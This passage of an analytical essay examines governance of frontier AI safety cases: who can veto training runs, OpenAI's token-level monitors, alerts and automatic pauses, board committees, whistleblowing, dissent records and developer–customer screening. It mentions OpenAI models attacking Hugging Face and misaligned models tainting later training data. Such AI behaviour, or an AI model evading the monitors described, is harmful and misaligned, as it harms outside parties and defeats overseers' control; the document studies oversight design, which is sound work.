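The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run alone. Safety staff had less power over deployment under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group could only advise, and an appendix gave the final decision, including whether to accept residual risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. A head of safety might therefore be able to stop a training run but only advise on the model's launch.

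*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, argued for spreading the power to stop across four groups. All four would have to approve a risky deployment, or continued development past a checkpoint, and each would have a "big red button" for emergencies. The commentary cited the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had advised against launching but had no veto, and the people who decided were under political pressure.

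The Challenger accident supports only part of this. The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, and the company at first recommended against launching in the cold. The presidential commission found that Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation, at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol had something close to a veto, but the managers who held it were under too much pressure from NASA to use it. A veto for the engineers might have saved the crew, but only if their managers could not have pressured them to give it up. Even the commentary calls the arrangement "easy to ignore" for a company that isn't serious about it.

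Giving three reviewers a veto can also weaken the review, because each can skim the safety case in the belief that the other two will read it closely. All three then sign, and after an accident each can point to the others' signatures. A reviewer with a veto can stop a run but usually can't repair it, so if the monitor misses attacks, the firm still has to make someone responsible for improving it.

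A single accountable executive has nobody else to rely on or blame, and can order repairs. The weakness is that the company needs to pressure only one person. Under the 2025 arrangement that person was the chief executive, who has a larger stake in a successful launch than almost anyone.

The better choice is to have both a single accountable executive and others with vetoes, and to keep their jobs separate. The accountable executive signs the safety case and answers for every claim in it. Each veto holder signs for the particular claims he or she has checked, so that the head of safety can't later say that checking the monitor was the chief scientist's job. Approval should also require an explicit yes from every veto holder. If silence counts as consent, a launch can go ahead because one of them was away and didn't respond.

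OpenAI's version is weak here because it lists the research head or vice president both as a reviewer and as one of the leaders who answer for the run. If the same person fills both roles, one of the three vetoes belongs to someone with a strong reason to let the run continue, and only the other two are much of a check.

A more basic objection is that the people holding the vetoes have no good standard to apply. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover therefore expects decisions to rest on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to continue, and companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover also thinks that waiting to intervene until a deployment would be dangerous is too late, and that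 blocking deployments misses other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research.

OpenAI's guidelines apply to training runs, before a model is ready for release, which partly answers the complaint about timing but not the one about standards. A company can reduce the problem with standards by writing down, before a run, what evidence would make each reviewer say no. People find it harder to explain away a failed test when doing so contradicts an earlier signed statement. But if Westover is right that no available evidence would be good enough, honest reviewers would veto the run, and a company that never vetoes a run has probably lowered its standard.

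Other developers divide the decision differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published such policies and that the policies usually included accountability practices. They vary in how much detail they give about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an "appropriate governance function" judges whether a safety case is adequate before release and before large-scale internal deployment. The framework doesn't define that function, so it could be an independent council or three executives with an interest in releasing the model.

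Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns the main decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to ensure that the company carries out the policy. The board and a separate trust have a role above them. Naming these roles doesn't make the people in them independent, and the chief executive has the same incentives as one at any other company, but an employee who doubts a claim knows whom to tell.

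### Monitoring and the power to stop

Approval rests on claims about the future, so someone has to notice when they stop being true. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company does this during research. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

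If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The burden of proof is in the right place, because doubt leads to a pause. But paging three teams creates a milder version of the unread-alert problem, because each team has some reason to wait for another. The research team has a further reason, since it loses its run if somebody presses the pause button. One named person on each shift should have to decide, with the other teams advising.

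Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert about it within the alert's time limit. Someone now has to act to keep the run going, rather than to stop it. The August rule about proving a false alarm is still needed, because someone could acknowledge the alert and then do nothing about it.

Automatic pauses give staff a new reason to tamper with the monitor. A monitor that catches nearly everything also raises many false alarms, and each one at night could halt an expensive run. A tired research team could most easily prevent this by reclassifying some priority alerts as routine. The safety team should control that classification and record every change, so that an auditor can compare the changes with the launch calendar.

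OpenAI's November account of its risk management described a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay therefore comes before the order. If an alert takes its full 30 minutes to go out and staff take another 30 to investigate, a model could continue for about an hour before anybody orders a stop.

### Withdrawal

A safety case can fail without an alert or any misbehavior by the model. For example, if a security researcher finds a flaw in the software that isolates the sandbox, the containment claim is no longer true. Under the September guidelines, a discovery that could invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause every training run that depends on it. The plan works only if someone has kept a list of which runs depend on which claims.

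Stopping the run may not be enough, because developers use models to write training data for other models and to grade their answers. A misaligned model can therefore influence later models even after the company has switched it off. OpenAI wants training teams to be able to identify every such use and undo its effects. The research team is best placed to keep a record of these uses, since nobody else sees where the data goes.

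For released models, the *Frontier Governance Framework* has OpenAI write down the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification for accepting a risk. If the company has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification for a model covered by the EU's AI Act, it reassesses the risk and updates its report as appropriate. Every six months, it also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it doesn't consider an update necessary if a more capable model is due within a month. That exception could apply often at a company with short release cycles, and customers may keep using the older model long after the new one appears.

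The claim owner is usually the first to know that a claim has failed, but may be reluctant to announce it. Anyone in the company should therefore be able to report a failure, and the head of safety should be able to withdraw the case without the owner's agreement. Restarting a run should require the full set of approvals again. Stopping a safe run wastes money and time, but restarting a dangerous one could harm people outside the company who had no say in the decision.

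After its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI paused frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gives some idea of what a head of safety would be asking colleagues to accept by ordering a pause.

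The guidelines also cover the investigation after a serious case of misaligned behaviour. Researchers run experiments to find out which part of training caused it, and employees can apply to see the original records. The company publishes its findings and tells affected third parties as soon as possible. Someone other than the leader of the failed run should direct the investigation, although the leader's team will have to do much of the work.

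### What was in force by November 2026

When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them. Their parts were at different stages by November:

- The alert system was already running in August. OpenAI required it for reinforcement learning runs and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as one called Sol. From 7 August it also covered every use of tools by the more powerful Astra models.
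- Safety cases and stage reviews were part of the process that OpenAI described on 18 November. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release.
- Access for outsiders had begun as a pilot. The guidelines open safety cases to internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, and give auditors enough access to verify them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced work with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised.
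- The dissent report, the three vetoes, the automatic pause and the link to performance reviews were among the recommendations that OpenAI was implementing in September.

It would be reasonable to treat that last group as under way until OpenAI publishes a safety case with its dissent report and the training team's reply. The stage reviews are firmer, but requiring a review doesn't settle who can fail a model.

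### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team used to assess whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. Nobody seemed to have lost a job, but Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

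OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin's article now opens with the company's reply and an admission that the outlet should have sought comment before publishing. It also points out that the two sides agree on the main arrangement, in which senior staff each take a subject, though they disagree about whether the result still counts as a team.

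For a safety case, the name matters less than who is responsible for the claims that cut across subjects. A cyber specialist can judge whether a model finds software flaws, and a specialist in self-improvement can judge whether it speeds up AI research. Neither would necessarily notice that the model could exploit software flaws to steal the computing power it needs for AI research. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the top claim about total risk. On OpenAI's account, that could be Jain, the head of safety, provided that Jain has staff whose job is to look for such combinations.

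The three vetoes may also not be independent of one another. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, an earlier reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to Chen, the chief research officer. If the head of safety reports to Glaese, and Glaese or Chen reviews a run for the research side, two of the three vetoes sit in one chain of command, and the head of safety would have to be willing to overrule a boss. The Code of Practice's pattern keeps the executive who monitors risk out of research management for this reason, so OpenAI would need someone other than Glaese in that role, perhaps its chief compliance officer.

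One argument for the merger is that safety staff inside the research organisation can influence the decisions that shape a model as people make them. Feakins and colleagues complained that AI safety cases start too late, after those decisions. This is a good reason to put the people who help draft safety cases in the research organisation, but the people who challenge and veto the cases need a separate line to the firm's leadership.

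Even a good allocation of roles lapses when people leave. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) listed four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI dismissed three more safety staff that autumn, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. When a claim owner leaves, the company should treat the claim as unowned until a named successor has read the evidence and accepted it. If a running model depends on the claim, the successor should do this before the owner's last day.

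## Boards and employees: who can overrule management

If every executive with a veto wants to launch a model, only the directors and employees can still obstruct the launch. Directors have legal authority over management but usually know little about the system. Employees know the system, and although they have almost no formal authority, a company can't do much without them.

OpenAI's board and employees came into conflict in November 2023. The board fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public,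 Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, 2026).

The board had used its most drastic power without the support of staff or investors. Delaying a single launch is a much smaller decision to defend, and a board with that power can use it more than once.

### What a board needs before it can stop a launch

A board-level check on a safety case needs four things:

- Authority to stop a particular launch or training run, without having to fire anyone.
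- Information that arrives before the decision, some of it from people who don't work for the executive proposing the launch.
- Staff of its own. Directors are part-time, and somebody has to read the whole safety case and ask for the test logs.
- Directors without conflicting duties. A director who also has to look after the shareholders has a reason to find the safety case convincing.

A board with full power to halt a launch can still fail if it has no independent way to check what management reports. Suppose the head of product truthfully tells a company's directors that staff have tested the monitor in a live drill, but doesn't mention that the drill took place on a weekday afternoon, so it didn't test nights or weekends. The directors approve the launch because nobody working for them has looked at the drill log.

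### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has two boards, one for a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and one for the public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this structure in October 2025 on a long list of conditions. Many of the conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board. When OpenAI first formed the committee, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

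The committee now has much more authority. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), it can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

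The committee has used these powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that it had "sort of formally requested a delay" of models twice. On many other occasions it delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter reported no pushback from management. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony as encouraging, though it has many complaints.

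In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The two delays described in the testimony are some evidence that it has, but outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. The lack of pushback could therefore mean that management respects the committee or that the committee has not yet asked management to give up much.

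The scope of the approval right is also unclear. The memorandum mentions halting releases. Pausing a training run might count as a safety measure too, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". A model can do harm before release, so a safety case for training or internal deployment shouldn't list the committee as an approver until someone has checked the contract.

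Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives all the safety information the board does. This is a generous right, but it depends on what management tells the directors. If they never hear about a problem, Kolter won't hear about it through this right either, and would have to know enough to ask. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation of that incident.

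The coalition also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The committee may still have help, since a couple of analysts could work for it without an announcement. But if its part-time directors rely on the company's safety staff for analysis, they are hearing from people whose managers want an approval.

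The nonprofit could fix this fairly easily. The company must supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

However, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website. When Not For Private Gain published its criticism in early September, Kolter was the only director who sat on just the nonprofit's board. Days later, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment met the attorneys general's requirement for a second director who isn't on both boards, about six weeks before the deadline. The Foundation said its governance is stronger with people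 "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

For the other nine, the agreements rely on a legal duty. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Directors on both boards also take annual training on their duties.

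The rule gives a director who wants to delay a launch a good answer to angry investors. It does less to restrain a director who wants to launch, because nobody can observe which consideration decided a vote. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such a director could sincerely believe that a model is safe and also run a company that needs it by the spring.

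OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by stating, in the annual public report that the agreements require, how many people work for the committee and when the committee learned of each serious incident.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which became publicly traded in November 2026, relies on an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose most of its directors. Anthropic designed the trust to insulate its five trustees from any financial interest in the company. In this respect the trustees are better placed than most of OpenAI's directors.

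The trust's authority is less direct. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but has no vote on general shareholder matters. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust can also stop company decisions. But the trust ordinarily influences the company through the directors it picks and the advice it gives. If trustees thought a launch was dangerous and the board disagreed, they might have to replace directors to prevent it, and the launch could easily happen first.

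A trust's board majority needs checking, because seats can be vacant. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats in October, four of which the trust could fill. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' three included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who breaks ties, so management would have won if the two groups had split over a launch.

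The founders hold 50.1% of the general voting power, which lets them choose the remaining directors. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not as an AI safety body. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't tell what information the trustees may demand or whether they have staff.

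Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, whereas OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' interests when making safety decisions. A company could reasonably combine Anthropic's more independent trustees with OpenAI's stricter rule.

### What employees know and whom they can tell

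Neither board will learn about most defeaters unless an employee reports them. In the invented company, the night-shift engineer knows that alerts sometimes wait six hours, but the three executives with vetoes have read only the drill report.

The engineer would normally tell a manager first, but the manager may be the person who promised that the monitor was ready. A workable escalation route lets the engineer go next to the head of safety and then directly to a director outside management, such as the chair of a safety committee. Each person on the route should have a deadline for replying in writing, because otherwise a manager can defeat an objection by promising to look into it and not answering until after the launch.

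California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires part of this. Large frontier developers must give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously, send the person who reported monthly updates on the inquiry, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. A director can then hear about a problem that management would have left out of a briefing. But a company that launches every few weeks can launch several times between quarterly reports. At OpenAI, the nonprofit is not the legal entity responsible for complying with SB 53, so someone has to make sure the reports also reach the nonprofit's committee.

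SB 53 also forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. California's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to a summary by TensorFeed. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

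The night engineer might well qualify, but a product manager who learns from customers that the monitor is easy to evade might not. Protection also depends on what the employee reports. A drill held at a convenient hour is a good reason to doubt a safety case, but it isn't illegal or, by itself, a substantial danger to the public. Other Californian law protects employees who report violations of any law, but that doesn't help much when the problem is legal. The law often won't protect people who report ordinary defeaters, so companies need to protect them.

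### The resignations and dismissals of 2026

Two researchers quit that autumn after giving up on persuading their employers. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development. He warned of human extinction and thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken".

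Robinson's complaint about rushed launches is more useful in a safety case than Coxon's objection to the whole enterprise. It is a reason to doubt any claim that rests on a hurried review, and a reviewer can check the dates. Coxon's objection could be right without bearing on any particular claim.

The dismissals are harder to interpret. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff around the start of October. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It gave no details. It also did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation, on which Korbak and Balesni had worked, or to the staff's dealings with METR, the outside group OpenAI had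 asked to examine the incident.

The three gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. All three denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model.

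Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish without revealing confidential information, and people who lose their jobs may leave out unflattering details. One fear expressed in the letter, that the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, has not come true, since OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors in November.

The letter also described current staff as "afraid to speak". This matters for a safety case whichever account is right, because an employee deciding whether to report a defeater will judge the risk of speaking up by what seems to have happened to colleagues. Employees who talk to outside assessors as part of their job also need to know exactly what would count as misconduct. OpenAI could reduce the fear without publishing personnel files by giving dismissed employees written reasons and having directors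 outside management review the dismissal of anyone who owns a safety claim or has an open objection.

On 24 November, Axios reported much wider doubts in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. Many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

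As Anthropic points out, a company that abandons a release because staff doubt the model's safety still needs a safety case for using the model internally.

### How responsible people can make up an irresponsible company

One explanation for why the companies carry on despite many employees' doubts is that a company's choices need not match the preferences of the people in it.

Suppose a company can race ahead, with a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, or go slowly, with a 10% chance of bankruptcy. Racing is better financially, because the company loses everything in either disaster and racing makes that half as likely. But going slowly is better for everyone else, including the company's own staff, because bankruptcy would harm them far less than the catastrophe.

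Employees might all prefer to go slowly and still be unable to slow the company down. The people most worried about the risk turn down job offers, or accept them and leave exhausted, so those who remain are less worried on average, even if no manager selected for it. Work is divided so that few people see enough evidence to be sure. An employee who objects alone bears all the consequences, and the company hires a replacement. Many employees also believe that their employer is more careful than its rivals and that slowing down would let a worse company take the lead. Staff at several companies can believe this at the same time, although most of them must be wrong.

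This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, though none of it proves that any particular company works this way. Some employees stay silent because they see their work as just a job, as many people at any large firm do. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) goes further, comparing the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluding that all three companies ultimately resolve tensions in favour of financial interest. Kolter's two delays suggest that this conclusion is slightly too broad, though nobody has published what the delays cost.

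Almost the entire staff of OpenAI signed the 2023 letter within three days, which shows that employees can coordinate when they want to. But they had a simple demand, a chief executive who welcomed it, and jobs available at Microsoft. Staff who want to delay a model because its monitor is unreliable have none of these advantages.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The explanation above gives his advice some support. If employees' views have little influence on a company's direction, a careful researcher who stays mainly contributes skill and a reassuring reputation. A researcher who leaves withdraws both and can speak more freely, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements.

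Christiano joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". A developer can slow down, share evidence about risk and work towards common standards without waiting for a government.

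Christiano's reasons apply best to a post like his, because he sits on a committee that can halt a release and does not depend on a manager for promotion. A junior researcher who stays to "have influence" may not have any. But if everyone with doubts leaves, only people who found the safety case convincing from the start will be left to write and check it.

A sensible test for staying in the job is whether the employee can stop something, or knows something the approvers would not otherwise hear. The night engineer meets the second condition as long as somebody reads the reports. Each disappointment can look too small to resign over, so anyone who stays for either reason should write down in advance what would change their mind, such as a launch that goes ahead with their objection unanswered.

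Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So his presence on the committee shouldn't count as evidence in a safety case, and neither should the presence of other people on the staff who are well known for worrying about AI.

### Recording dissent in the safety case

A formal dissent report contains the objections of the person assigned to write it. Other employees may have objections too, and some will still be unresolved on launch day. A safety case should list these next to the claims they concern. For the night engineer, the entry might look like this:

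| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff read every alert within an hour. |
| Objection | On three of the last four Sunday nights one engineer covered two products, and the longest wait was six hours. |
| Raised by | A security engineer, who approved this wording |
| Reply | A second engineer starts in March. |
| Status | Unresolved. The objector does not accept the reply, because the launch is in January. |
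| Risk accepted by | The accountable executive, by name |
| What would settle it | A drill at three on a Sunday morning with no wait over an hour |

An objector who fears retaliation should be able to approve the wording anonymously. The claim owner can reply to the entry, but only the objector or an independent reviewer can close it. The entry stays open if the objector resigns or is fired.

The accountable executive can still delay the launch, weaken the claim to "within six hours" and check whether the top claim still holds, or accept the residual risk and sign for it. Accepting the risk doesn't make the original claim true, so the safety case has to use the six-hour figure in the meantime.

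General doubts of the kind that Axios reported won't fit in such a table, because they aren't objections to a specific claim. The company could instead run an anonymous survey asking everyone who has read the evidence whether they believe the top claim, and report the result. If nine out of 30 say no, that doesn't settle whether the claim is true. But their jobs, and often their shares, depend on the launch, so nine noes from them should worry an approver more than nine from outsiders.

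The directors who can stop the launch should receive the full list of objections and the survey at least a week before they decide, and should not receive them through the executive who wants their approval.

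## Dividing the case between the developer, API customers and end users

A developer's board can halt a launch, but afterwards much of what keeps the safety case true depends on API customers. The developer has to tell each customer what the safety case requires of the customer's product, and the customer has to show that the product meets those requirements.

### Splitting the argument at the interface

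Suppose a customer of the invented company sells a coding assistant to small businesses. The assistant sends requests to the model through the API and screens the answers before showing them. The API is a sensible place to divide the argument. The developer states what it guarantees and under which conditions of use, and the customer argues that its application meets those conditions. Each names the evidence it will share.

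| | Developer | API customer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 request in 100,000 is a harmful one that gets past the safeguards. | The assistant meets the developer's conditions, and its screen stops 90% of the harmful answers that reach it. |
| Conditions or assumptions | The customer sends a separate identifier for each end user, connects only the tools on an agreed list, and uses the version of the model that both companies tested. | End users are businesses whose identity the customer has checked. |
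| Evidence it shares | Miss rates for each type of attack, known weaknesses, and advance notice of changes | Results of test attacks on its screen, the list of connected tools, and a record of when the screen was off |
| Evidence it keeps | The wording of attacks that still work | The content of its users' code |
| Claim owner | A named manager who can tighten the safeguards or close the API | A named engineer who can take the assistant offline |

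The conditions must be specific enough for someone to check. A customer can show that it has followed "do not connect a network scanner", but "use the model responsibly" is too vague to check. A customer that wants to connect a scanner then has to ask the developer, and the two companies can decide who will test the model with the scanner.

Narrow conditions shift work from the developer to its customers. If the developer tests the model with only three tools, every customer that needs a fourth has to run its own tests, probably with less skill. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds a similar choice in European law. A company's first official assessment of a system can cover more of the system's later changes if it is broader, so its scope affects who has to pay for reassessment.

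Schnurr also uses an imaginary hospital to show why both companies need notice of changes, even good ones. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses the first system's score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system hasn't changed, but it now receives scores unlike those its own vendor tested it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse.

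A new model version could do the same to the coding assistant's screen. When the developer changes the model, the customer's half of the safety case should lapse until the customer reruns its tests. The developer therefore has a strong reason to keep the old version available for a few weeks.

### What each side cannot see

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a position paper from the software industry group BSA, also describes the gaps in knowledge that Reed and colleagues found along the supply chain. BSA, whose members would gain from narrower duties, wants the law to give each company duties that fit its role.

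With the coding assistant, the developer sees a request to find weaknesses in some software but can't tell whether the software belongs to the person asking. The customer could find out by making users prove they control a website before the assistant will test it. But the customer can't see when the same person is sending other parts of an attack through six other companies' products. Only the developer could notice that, and only if the customers' identifiers let it match the accounts.

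Contracts can make companies share some of this information. Reed and colleagues point to British financial regulation, under which a firm that outsources its IT must ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service. The supplier must also give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect AI companies to resist similar promises about agents, because an agent's actions can be so hard to predict. Customers also can't request a test result that they don't know exists.

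The division of responsibilities also depends on bargaining power. Banks have negotiated specific terms with developers because regulators hold banks directly liable for failures, according to *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim's report on a discussion in Singapore among people from industry, government and academia. Other customers may face a "take it or leave it" contract. A three-person startup will probably accept the terms it is offered, including a promise to screen every answer, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it does the screening.

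### Who owns a missing screen

Suppose the API handles 10 million requests a month, and 1 in 100,000 is a harmful request that gets past the developer's safeguards. That leaves 100 a month. If every customer screens the answers and catches 90% of the harmful ones, 10 remain.

Suppose customers with 20% of the traffic have no screen. All 20 harmful answers in their share get through, along with 8 of the 80 in the rest, for a total of 28. A safety case that assumed all traffic was screened would have understated the number by almost two thirds.

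Even 28 may be too low, because that figure is for attackers spread evenly among the customers, and attackers look for the easiest route. If 60% of the harmful requests went to the unscreened products, 64 would get through, and if all of them went there, the screens would block none.

The calculation also assumes that a customer's screen catches 90% of the requests that the developer missed, which are the difficult ones. A customer with a filter similar to the developer's would probably miss many of the same attacks. If the screens caught only half of the requests that the developer missed, 60 would remain even with the attackers evenly spread.

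Customers without a second screen can't be held responsible for lacking one, since they never agreed to build it. The developer's product team decides who gets access, so it should own the claim that all traffic passes through a second screen. The team could refuse access to customers that have none, or run a screen for them and charge for it. Otherwise the developer must use the higher number. A customer with a screen owns a smaller claim about how well that screen works.

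The developer should count a customer's screen only when three things are true:

- The customer has agreed to run it, and has named someone who can keep it running.
- The developer has tested it with attacks that got past the developer's own safeguards.
- Somebody at the developer would notice if the customer switched it off.

Until then, the safety case should treat the screen as catching nothing. A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the screen catches 18 of 20 test attacks, its measured rate is 90%, but its true rate could easily be 70%. If it catches 180 of 200, the true rate is unlikely to be below 85%. The safety team should run these tests rather than the product team, which would lose a customer if the screen failed.

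### Why a weak rule for customers can reduce safety

A developer allowed to count its customers' screening in its safety case also has a reason to spend less on its own safeguards. If it relaxed them until 1 request in 10,000 got past, 1,000 harmful requests would reach the customers each month. Even if every customer screened, 100 would remain, as many as with the original safeguards and no customer screening.

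Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this incentive with a game. The players are a regulator, a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's technology. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
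3. The developer pays to raise the technology to some level of safety, or withdraws.
4. The specialist pays to raise it further, or withdraws. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.
5. The firms divide the revenue, which depends on the final level of safety.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero to *b*₀, and the specialist raises it from there to *b*₁. If the developer's share of the revenue is *s*, the profits are:

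- Developer: *s* × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₀ × *b*₀²
- Specialist: (1 − *s*) × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two firms' costs. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Laufer and colleagues set *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1 in their main examples. With the revenue split equally, the formulas give these results:

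| Minimum safety | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

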